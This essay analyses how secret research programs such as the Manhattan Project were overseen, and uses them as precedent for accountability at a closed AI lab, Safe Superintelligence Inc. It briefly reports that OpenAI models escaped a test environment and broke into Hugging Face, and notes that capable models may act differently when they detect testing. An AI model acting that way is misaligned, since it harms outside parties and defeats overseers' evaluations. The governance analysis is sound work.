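# Oversight of secret research programs as precedent for a closed superintelligence lab

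## What accountability means when nothing is published

Governments and companies sometimes keep a research program secret from the public but let a few outsiders supervise it. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, this way. Lockheed built spy planes for the CIA under similar terms, and drug companies still test new compounds on patients while the regulator keeps their files confidential. Outsiders usually learn what researchers are doing through open publication, so each of these programs needed another way to hold researchers to account. The same problem now arises with the closed lab, a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) but releases no products and publishes little or nothing about its methods, results or safety work.

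### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The main example of a closed superintelligence lab is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, launched in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The previous November, Sutskever had joined a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, whose only goal and product is a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. A straight-shot lab skips the chatbots and coding tools that other labs sell along the way. SSI also promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders check this.

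According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said at the launch that he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation. He was talking about how serious the danger is, but the comparison also raises the question of outside oversight, because US nuclear power plants operate under federal licenses and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at them.

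Money has not been a constraint for SSI, which employs roughly fifty people. The company announced $1 billion from venture capital firms in September 2024 (Safe Superintelligence, *Updates*, 2025). It raised $2 billion more in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. On July 27, 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had also invested in SSI and that its new Vera Rubin machines would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. NVIDIA did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cited a Bloomberg report of $5 billion.

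The unusual part of the announcement was a remark that Nvidia had acted "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Journalists read a good deal into this. 余 (2026) inferred in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, that Nvidia had apparently confirmed important progress. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) attributed a statement about significant research milestones to Nvidia. The announcement mentions no milestones, only Sutskever's own comment that the research is worth scaling up.

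A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first model within days. Globes also relayed second-hand claims that the model could update its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while reading a document. But by November 14, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months of existence, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). No release, of safety research or anything else, is known as of early December 2026, though SSI may be sharing work privately. In its longer forecast, FutureSearch gave a 42% chance that SSI will show the public nothing through the end of 2028.

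### The reasons for secrecy

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says it releases no products so that it can "scale in peace", with its safety, security and progress insulated from short-term commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that companies that sell products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that it is nice to stay out of it and emerge only when ready.

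He was vaguer about protecting methods. When Patel asked how a machine might learn as efficiently as a person does, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and that circumstances, which he did not specify, made it hard to go into detail. He also remarked that AI now has more companies than ideas. His reason may be commercial, since a small lab with a good idea has a lot to lose by publishing it if ideas are scarce.

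Another reason not to publish is to avoid helping rivals, which Sutskever cited before SSI existed. In March 2023, when The Verge asked him why OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's technical details, he cited competition first and safety second. He also predicted that within a few years everyone would see that giving away very powerful AI was unwise.

These reasons justify less secrecy than they appear to. Freedom from the market explains why a lab sells nothing, but not why it publishes no safety research, since publishing it requires neither customers nor a sales team. The worries about methods and rivals are good arguments against telling everybody, but much weaker ones against telling a single competent outsider who has agreed to keep quiet. They still have some force there, because each additional reader could leak the information.

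Sutskever has become less sure of the plan. Asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot, he told Patel "Maybe". He said he now places more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because people cannot imagine a powerful system until they see one. He expects governments and the public to want to act once AI is visibly powerful. Patel objected that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. That may be right, but it leaves open who checks the work before the first release, the period that worries critics who oppose any secret development of superintelligence.

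### Risk without products

A lab with no customers can still use its AI systems to write code, run experiments, or help design the next system. Using a system only within the company that developed it is called internal deployment. A model in internal use or under test can harm people outside the company, whether or not they are customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during internal testing. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, as 余 reported, was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The models had found weaknesses in the closed environment meant to contain them.

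The other route to harm is slower and, for a superintelligence lab, probably more important. Patel raised the possibility with Sutskever that a learning algorithm could become as good as its makers at AI research, and that the company could then have the algorithm improve itself. This could all happen on the company's own computers. If it did, the most consequential changes to the system would come before any launch, and outsiders who waited for the launch would be judging the results of decisions already made.

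One objection is that a lab of fifty people is unlikely to get that far. Before the Nvidia deal, Sutskever argued that the gap in computing power for research is smaller than it appears from the headline figures, because the larger companies spend much of what they raise on running models for customers and on the engineers and salespeople that products require. Patel disagreed, citing public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, against the $3 billion that SSI had then raised in total. The tenfold increase in computing power has since weakened his objection.

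A product launch also gives governments an occasion to assess a model, and that occasion doesn't arise if a lab never launches anything. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public got access.

### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition doesn't require openness to the public, so a closed lab could still be accountable.

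The forum can be a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a professional body. Consequences can be formal, like a fine or a dismissal, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Accountability requires information, questioning and the possibility of consequences. A company that posts a safety report but answers no questions about it has informed people without becoming accountable to them. If it lets an adviser ask anything but can ignore the adviser's conclusions without consequences, it is receiving advice and still isn't accountable.

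On this account, publication is one way of getting information to a forum. Bovens writes that openness may give a forum what it needs but does not guarantee that any particular body will examine the material. A forum can also learn what it needs without publication, in a closed hearing, from a confidential file, or by sending someone to look.

Bovens reserves the phrase *public* accountability for accounts that people give in the open. When they give them behind closed doors, citizens can't tell whether the forum asked good questions, or any at all, so part of the accountability problem moves from the lab to the overseer.

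### Who may lift the secrecy

What a forum may learn depends on whose secret it is. "Secret research" covers at least three legal situations, which differ most in who has the power to end the secrecy.

| Kind of secrecy | Who may see the material | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| State classification | People whom the government has cleared (officially permitted to see classified information) and who need it for their work | The government alone |
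| Trade secrecy | Anyone the company chooses, usually under a nondisclosure agreement | The company, at any time; a court can compel limited disclosure |
| Regulatory confidentiality | The company and the regulator's staff | The company, for its own data; the regulator only where the law allows |

Under US classification rules, the official who classified a discovery, or that official's successor or superior, decides whether it can be revealed, and the scientist who made it has no right to do so. The rules for nuclear weapons design are stricter, because the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. By contrast, the owner of a trade secret can give up its protection at any time. US law protects commercially valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Regulatory confidentiality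 adds protection for secrets that a company gives to an agency, by forbidding the agency's staff to pass them on.

As far as outsiders can tell, SSI's secrecy is trade secrecy. SSI could therefore admit an overseer without any government's permission, but no official gains a right of entry merely by holding a security clearance. Classification usually comes with a potential forum, even though it sounds like the most closed of the three arrangements. The government that keeps the secret is normally also the sponsor, which pays for the program, receives its results and can end it. Under trade secrecy, the only such body is the investors. Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product.

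### The five questions

Bovens's definition is abstract, and the people running almost any secret program can name somebody who knew about it. Five questions help show how much accountability that knowledge provided.

1. **Who was told?** A program may have informed a whole committee, or one friendly official.
2. **What could they see?** Raw results and a tour of the laboratory are very different from a summary that the program's managers wrote.
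3. **Could they judge it?** Access is of little use to people who lack the training, the time or the staff to understand what they are looking at.
4. **What could they stop?** This asks for more than Bovens does. Consequences in his sense can arrive afterwards, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.
5. **Whom could they tell?** An overseer whose warning is ignored needs somewhere else to take it.

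Ordinary published science does well on most of these. A chemist who publishes a paper shows everyone, including rivals who would like to find a mistake, the method, the results and often the data, though seldom the failed runs. Some readers have the training to judge the work and can repeat it. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists who were free to share their findings with anyone, reported repeating 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the repeats did.

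Published science is poor at stopping dangerous work in time. An editor can retract a paper and a funder can refuse the next grant, but by then the experiment is over. Some bodies can stop dangerous work in advance, such as the ethics committees that review experiments on people, but they usually work from unpublished protocols. Even open science therefore leaves its most urgent decisions to small groups reading confidential documents.

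Secrecy mainly removes the uninvited expert who knows enough to find an error and owes the researchers nothing. When research is secret, somebody has to choose who reads it. SSI agreed to let in Nvidia, the only outsider publicly known to have examined its research closely. Nvidia surely has engineers who could follow the work, and it could have withheld its money and chips. But it came as a prospective investor and supplier, and neither company has said what Nvidia saw, whether it looked at safety at all, or whom it could tell if it found something alarming.

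## Review by a project's own scientists: atmospheric ignition and accidental chain reactions

The simplest way to check secret research is internal technical review, in which colleagues with full access to a project examine one of its dangers and no outsider sees their work. This takes few resources and reveals no secrets, because the reviewers already know them. The Manhattan Project relied on it for the largest danger anyone there thought of, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

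### The question of atmospheric ignition

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might function. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller, one of the group, was more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, and hoped to start it with the heat of a fission bomb. He asked whether the same heat could also start fusion in the nitrogen in the air. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the burning might spread around the planet.

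Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on vacation in Michigan. The two men concluded that only further experiments could rule out atmospheric ignition, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he recalled finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said that Teller was soon convinced, that Oppenheimer was too when he got back, and that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations.

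The project fired its first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, before anyone had done the experiments to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. There was little time to address late doubts, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, was displeased at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people down. James Conant, one of the project's senior civilian officials, had also heard the jokes. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

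### The calculation in LA-602

The fullest surviving version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote it at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bombs. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is hard to tell how closely the 1946 text follows the reasoning behind the decision to go ahead with the test.

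Konopinski and his co-authors compared the rate at which burning air would gain energy with the rate at which it would lose it. The gain comes from fusion. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion can rearrange themselves into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus. This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times what an atom yields in ordinary burning. The loss comes from radiation. Hot nuclei share their energy with the electrons around them, and a fast electron gives off x-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is transparent to those x-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. The authors called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

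safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

Burning can sustain itself only where this factor falls below 1.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed the worst. In their most pessimistic version, the nuclei react every time they touch, and every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), which they found disquieting. Real explosions don't come close to that temperature. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that they heat the air to a few million degrees.

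The burning region would also have to be large. At the dangerous temperature, the helium nuclei from each reaction would travel about 57 meters before giving up their energy, so a smaller fireball would lose its heat to the cold air around it. By the report's figures, heating a sphere of that radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand metric tons of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity test fissioned about one kilogram.

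The report's conclusion is less confident than these numbers suggest. The report could not rule out that air might burn in a less simple way than the one it analyzed. It called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of good experiments to support it.

The further work supported LA-602. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the calculation from first principles. They reached essentially the same answer, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan published. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, did not learn directly why anyone wanted them, according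 to Wiescher and Langanke. That probably did no harm here, but someone who doesn't know what a measurement is for is less likely to notice if it is the wrong one.

### Compton's three in a million

The public first heard of the question in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the key passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in one million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

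Three in a million was thus the highest risk Compton would accept, though "slightly less" makes it sound like an estimate too. Later writers mostly treated it as one. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley did so in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In his reply to Dudley, Bethe rejected the use of any probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

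The figure may not be Compton's. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. In the memoir, Compton described a stricter condition, that nobody should make the bombs unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's. If Bethe was right, Compton, the only superior Oppenheimer is known to have consulted, lacked the evidence he needed to apply his own rule for stopping the project.

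LA-602 contains no probability. If its physics is right and complete, the chance of ignition is zero, as Bethe said, so a figure like three in a million can only express how likely the physics is to be wrong. The project's scientists disagreed about that likelihood. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller spoke of "our assurance of one in a million", which later measurements and calculations had improved to one in many trillions. In October 1945 he had written to Fermi that the risk was greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the comparison favor it. But he had also helped do the work, and he didn't describe it as a proof.

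### Castle Bravo

A later test showed that nuclear weapons designers could make serious mistakes about fusion. On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of five to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but it yielded 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

The error concerned the fuel, a lithium compound in which about 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The designers counted on neutrons turning the lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and treated the lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons also produce tritium by breaking up lithium-7, and the extra tritium added to the explosion. According to the Nuclear Museum, fallout covered 7,000 square miles and contaminated American servicemen, people on nearby atolls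 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord sees this as a reason to be less impressed by the ignition review, because the Bravo scientists had worked on their calculation for much longer than the ignition reviewers and knew more about fusion. He would want the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation to be below 1%, and he is not sure that it was. Even 1% is more than three thousand times Compton's three in a million. Most errors would not have meant that the atmosphere ignited, but anyone who quotes a risk of a few in a million is also claiming to be almost never wrong about this kind of physics.

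The comparison is a little unfair to LA-602. Bravo's designers wanted an accurate forecast, so leaving out a reaction directly changed their answer. Konopinski and his co-authors wanted an upper limit, and the energy of a real bomb fell many orders of magnitude short of it. But such margins protect better against a wrong number than against a missing process, which was the mistake in Bravo. The doubt at the end of LA-602 concerned the same kind of omission. The ignition verdict was right, and the margins make it unlikely that luck had much to do with it, but one correct verdict is weak evidence that a project's own reviewers will catch what its designers have overlooked.

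Ord proposes two remedies that would have kept the secret. The project could have appointed a red team to argue the opposing case as strongly as possible, or asked a separate team of atomic scientists to analyze the problem without seeing the first team's reasoning. Breit's group came close to this kind of independent analysis six years after Trinity.

### Compartmentalization at Oak Ridge

A reviewer's warning helps only if it reaches the people who handle the dangerous material. The Manhattan Project made that difficult through compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their task required. At Oak Ridge, where plants enriched uranium for the bomb, most workers did not know what they were making.

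Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, described in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, how the physicist Emilio Segrè went to Oak Ridge to check the plant's measurements, despite the Army's reluctance. Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the enriched product the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

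The Army had considered the danger but misjudged it. Its officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, the isotope the plant was concentrating. A chain reaction in bare metal takes tens of kilograms, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough. The burst of radiation from such an accident could kill anyone standing nearby, though the accident would not level the plant as a bomb would.

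Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much was safe. Feynman, who delivered the results, found that Segrè had missed some hazards, such as containers stacked on both sides of the same wall. An officer wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Using words Oppenheimer had supplied, Feynman answered that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how it worked. The colonel in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought, and engineers then redesigned the plant. Feynman told this story thirty years later and liked to entertain, so he may have embellished the dialogue.

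The reviewers succeeded at Oak Ridge because the Army needed Los Alamos to vouch for the plant, and Feynman could refuse. He was also right that rules alone were not enough. Rules only cover situations that someone foresaw, and a foreman who understands how water affects neutrons can recognize a new one.

A closed lab that limits what its staff know could create the same hazard. OpenAI's models had to escape a test environment before they could break into Hugging Face. An engineer who builds such an environment without knowing how well the model can hack is in much the same position as the workers with the uranium solution.

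### Daghlian and Slotin

The physicists who ran the most dangerous experiments at Los Alamos knew exactly what could start a chain reaction. To find out how close a plutonium core was to sustaining one, they surrounded it by hand with materials that reflect neutrons back into it. On the night of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was doing this with only a security guard in the room when he dropped a heavy tungsten carbide brick onto the core. The radiation killed him 25 days later. A laboratory committee then called for at least two people at every such experiment and for instruments with audible alarms. Designers started work on remotely operated equipment, but physicists continued to do the experiments by hand.

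Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was using the same core to show colleagues a similar experiment. As he lowered a beryllium shell over the core, he kept the gap open with a screwdriver, having removed the spacers that would have stopped the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the shell away at once, which probably saved the seven other people in the room. He died nine days later. Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working this way. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand, and operators ran them by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

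Slotin understood the danger as well as anyone, so more expertise would not have helped him. He needed a colleague or superior with the authority and the will to take the screwdriver away. The rules adopted after Daghlian's death required somebody else to be present, and seven other people were present at Slotin's demonstration.

### Internal review in a closed lab

A closed lab's own researchers would do well on two of the five questions, since they can see everything and are probably as able as anyone to judge it. But the lab's managers choose these researchers, who share the lab's hopes. Ord worries that wartime scientists were prone to motivated thinking because the bomb would benefit their country. Employees who own shares in an AI company may also have a financial motive.

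It is uncertain whether the reviewers could have stopped the bomb. Compton said he would have stopped it, but he never had to, and by 1945 the decision to test lay with Groves and his superiors in Washington. Reviewers who lost the argument inside the project could not legally have taken it to anyone who lacked clearance.

One outsider objected, but only after the war. In early 1946, as the Navy prepared to test an atomic bomb underwater, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate known for his work on high pressures, worried that it might ignite the sea. He admitted to Bethe that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that the reasoning that would justify even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe appeared "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, with no known effect. Bridgman was wrong about the sea, but his complaint about the reasoning was fair, because knowing how nitrogen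 nuclei collide does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk everybody else should bear. The ignition review did not cover Trinity's fallout, and the moral objections that some project scientists raised to using the bomb were a separate matter.

Bethe assured readers of the *Bulletin* in March 1946 that neither air nor water could explode, but the public could not see the calculation until LA-602 was declassified in the 1970s. Dudley's mistaken alarm in 1975 helped prompt physicists at Lawrence Livermore to publish a fuller analysis in 1979, which again ruled out ignition.

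An AI lab has a harder problem because scientists could calculate a bomb's physics in advance, but they cannot yet do the same for an AI system's behavior. Konopinski and his colleagues had equations for collisions and radiation, and they could use the worst plausible value for any number they lacked. AI researchers know the arithmetic a model performs, but they cannot derive from it what the model will do in a new situation. They have to test it and extrapolate, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A reviewer in a closed lab is therefore more like the designers of Castle Bravo, who trusted a list of the reactions they knew about, than like Konopinski.

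This also makes a second opinion harder to get. Breit's group could redo the ignition calculation from the laws of physics, but a second team checking an AI system would need the model, enough computing power to run its own tests, and the records of earlier tests, including the ones that went badly. A closed lab could give all of this to a few people under a nondisclosure agreement, have them report to someone other than the head of research, and let them delay a training run. SSI has not said publicly whether anyone there has that power.

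## Safety officers with advice but no authority: the Manhattan Project's doctors and the Trinity test

The Manhattan Project also employed doctors and physicists whose main job was safety. They set exposure limits, measured radiation and advised commanders on who might get hurt, but they could rarely overrule anyone. This arrangement came under the most strain at the Trinity test, which dropped radioactive dust on ranches and small towns whose residents knew nothing about the bomb. Many of the doctors' plans, readings and letters survive.

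### The doctors and their superiors

The project's first large medical group was the Health Division of Compton's Chicago laboratory, under Robert Stone. In the spring of 1943, Groves created a separate military program that took over Stone's powers. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was frustrated that scientists' efforts to define radiation hazards threatened to delay the weapon. He chose Stafford Warren, a radiologist at the University of Rochester, to run the new program. Warren became an Army colonel, moved to Oak Ridge and advised Groves personally. He and Stone clashed over military control and over whether to concentrate on wartime needs or long-term learning.

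The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project, wrote in its official history that Warren's section existed to "supervise and advise" and to help the work along by keeping employees healthy. The section set limits for radiation and toxic chemicals across dozens of plants and laboratories. Compartmentalization made setting these limits harder, because researchers on related projects risked repeating one another's work.

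Louis Hempelmann led the Health Group at Los Alamos. He worked for Oppenheimer, and Warren supervised his medical program from Oak Ridge. For the Trinity test, his doctors and radiation monitors also became one of seven groups under the physicist Kenneth Bainbridge, the test director. Each of Hempelmann's superiors answered to someone whose job was to produce a bomb.

### Hempelmann's plan

In June 1945, Hempelmann set out his group's role in a plan later published as *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations* (1976). The group would "act in an advisory capacity and avoid direct orders" except in an emergency. Bainbridge would decide whether staff could do something hazardous, and Army intelligence would evacuate towns if the doctors advised it. The group also had to keep records that might have "medico-legal bearing", meaning they could be evidence in lawsuits.

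*Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976), the official report on the test, includes the full plan, which goes further in one place by giving the medical consultants the "ultimate decision" on evacuating a town once they had the readings. By the day of the test, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, only Joseph Hoffman, the physicist in charge of monitoring outside the site, had formal authority to order an evacuation. The safety staff therefore had some power, but only over what happened after the explosion.

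Four other people were to decide whether to set off the bomb: Oppenheimer, Bainbridge, Groves's deputy Thomas Farrell, and the meteorologist Jack Hubbard. Any one of them could call off the test by voting no. None was a doctor, though Hubbard could have objected on the towns' behalf, since wind and rain would determine where the fallout landed.

Hubbard's veto was weak in practice. He expected more suitable weather on July 18 or 19 and considered July 16 only a possible date. But the project's leaders had promised Washington a test as soon as possible after July 15, and he agreed to go ahead. On paper he could have stopped the test, but he would have been defying Groves, who had already lost confidence in him and had brought in another forecaster a few days earlier.

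### The fallout warning

On May 7, 1945, Bainbridge's team held a rehearsal with 108 tons of ordinary high explosive. They dissolved a uranium slug from a reactor and threaded tubes of the radioactive solution through the stack to see where the material went. Smaller experiments had suggested that about 10% of the radioactivity would stay in the soil nearby. Only 2% did, and the rest rose as high as 15,000 feet.

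Hempelmann found this reassuring. A year later he still thought it very unlikely that any of the material had reached the ground. But two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, worked out that a nuclear explosion would be more dangerous because it would suck up desert dust. Radioactive material would condense on the grains, and some of them would soon fall. They warned of a "definite danger" that this dust would land on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They estimated that a person there could receive about 22 roentgens within hours. The roentgen (R) was the standard unit for exposure to gamma rays, the penetrating radiation that fallout gives off.

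Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed him and Magee, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research organization that publishes declassified documents. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose, even under the most extreme assumptions. He expected nobody outside the test area to receive a measurable dose. Hempelmann and his deputy, James Nolan, took a position in between. They thought serious harm was less likely than Hirschfelder and Magee did, but they wanted to be able to evacuate people.

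Groves had to approve the evacuation plan, so Nolan flew to Oak Ridge to show it to him. Nolan said years later that Groves asked him whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper publisher known for sensational stories. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract reporters and expose the project. He had already rejected warning residents in advance, and he approved the plan only after Warren, who outranked Nolan, intervened.

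The Army assembled 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles and enough supplies to shelter about 450 people for two days. It also prepared two false press releases. The first blamed the explosion on an ammunition dump. The second added that the dump had contained gas shells, which would have let the Army move families out of their homes for 24 hours without revealing the bomb.

### Setting the evacuation threshold

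Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved an evacuation threshold. The Army would move people if their total dose was going to reach 60 to 100 R. On July 14, Warren, Hempelmann and Warren's deputy, Hymer Friedell, settled on 75 R over two weeks, with a peak rate of 15 R per hour.

The ordinary limit for project workers was 0.1 R per day. The comparison with the threshold is simple:

60 R ÷ 0.1 R = 600

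100 R ÷ 0.1 R = 1,000

The National Security Archive describes the threshold as "some 50 times" the daily limit, which does not fit its own figures. The dose that is 50 times the daily limit is 5 R, the most that Hempelmann's plan advised anyone to accept in a single exposure. The 75 R threshold is about 54 times two weeks of the daily limit, or 1.4 R. That is probably the fairer comparison, because the 75 R was itself a two-week total.

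The doctors chose the threshold to prevent immediate injury. Hempelmann and Nolan had assured Bainbridge that 68 R over two weeks would do no permanent damage and would probably not even make a person sick. According to *The Trinity Test*, part of a CDC-funded history of releases from Los Alamos, the project's radiation specialists had not yet turned their attention to long-term effects. Today the US Department of Energy allows its workers about 5 R a year.

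Hempelmann's plan was much more cautious about the project's own staff. People in the observation shelters, six miles from the bomb, were to leave at once if the reading outside reached 0.1 R per hour. The peak rate that the doctors accepted for towns was 150 times higher. The difference was partly practical, since the staff had cars waiting and could leave without revealing the test. But unlike the residents, the staff had agreed to be there, so it would have made more sense to give the residents the stricter limit.

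### The morning of July 16

Rain delayed the test from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m. After the test, the monitors first thought the cloud was heading northwest and tried to check a ranch in that direction. A military policeman would not let them in without permission from base camp, and the permission arrived only after they believed the cloud had passed. Most of the fallout was drifting northeast.

At 8:30, Magee, who had helped write the fallout warning, measured about 20 R per hour in a canyon some 20 miles from the explosion. Another team soon found 6.5 R per hour near the village of Bingham and drove to tell Hoffman that this was close to the evacuation limit. At 9:05, seven miles east of Bingham, Hoffman measured 15 R per hour, exactly the limit. A courier told base camp that projected doses had reached 90% of what the doctors would tolerate.

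Hoffman did not order an evacuation, because the readings began to fall and he believed that nobody lived where they were highest. He released the soldiers at about 1 p.m. Later that afternoon, a recording meter in the town of Carrizozo ran off its scale, and officials again discussed moving people. The radiation there turned out to be slight. Monitors farther north, who had driven out of radio range, were still finding fallout as far as 112 miles away while base camp was telling Washington that the danger was diminishing.

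The observers in the north shelter had left within minutes of the test, some so hastily that they ruined their tires. They left because one meter there had a faulty zero setting and a remote sensor showed radiation rising. Their film badges later showed no dose above 0.1 R. A doubtful reading was enough reason for the staff to leave, and a false alarm did little damage. An unnecessary evacuation of Bingham would have been more conspicuous, though the Army's press statement that day had already mentioned gas shells and said that a few civilians might have to leave.

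### The Ratliff family

Before the test, Army intelligence agents had tried to map everyone living within 40 miles, but missed several families. On July 17, Hempelmann and Friedell went to find out why the canyon readings were so high. They found an adobe house, hidden from the road about a mile from the worst spot, where a couple named Ratliff lived with their young grandson. The two doctors decided not to evacuate the family for the time being, because the radiation there was by then relatively low.

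Hempelmann later estimated that the Ratliffs had received 47 R in the first two weeks, about 33 times what the daily limit for workers would have allowed. Nobody had measured the radiation at their house on the first day, so he worked backward from later readings.

Historians disagree about whether the project broke its own rules. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* points out that the Ratliffs' dose was far below 75 R. The CDC history finds that some measurements and projections exceeded the limits, and that the Army still evacuated nobody, though it had troops, supplies and a cover story ready. The disagreement is partly about different limits. Radiation in the canyon exceeded the hourly limit, but the Ratliffs' estimated total dose stayed under the two-week limit.

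Both limits covered only gamma rays from outside the body. The Ratliffs drank rainwater that ran off their tin roof into a cistern, and it rained the night after the test. Hempelmann and his colleagues understood that the rain could have carried radioactive material into the family's drinking water. They took samples, but apparently nobody warned the family.

Over the next two years, doctors and Army agents visited the ranch at least seven times under various pretexts. They did not explain why they had come, even after the government announced the bomb, so secrecy is a poor excuse for most of this silence. In 1986, Hempelmann said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but that neither they nor the project could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it." The cattle were harder to ignore because the fallout had visibly burned their backs. The Army bought 75 of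 them and kept some for study.

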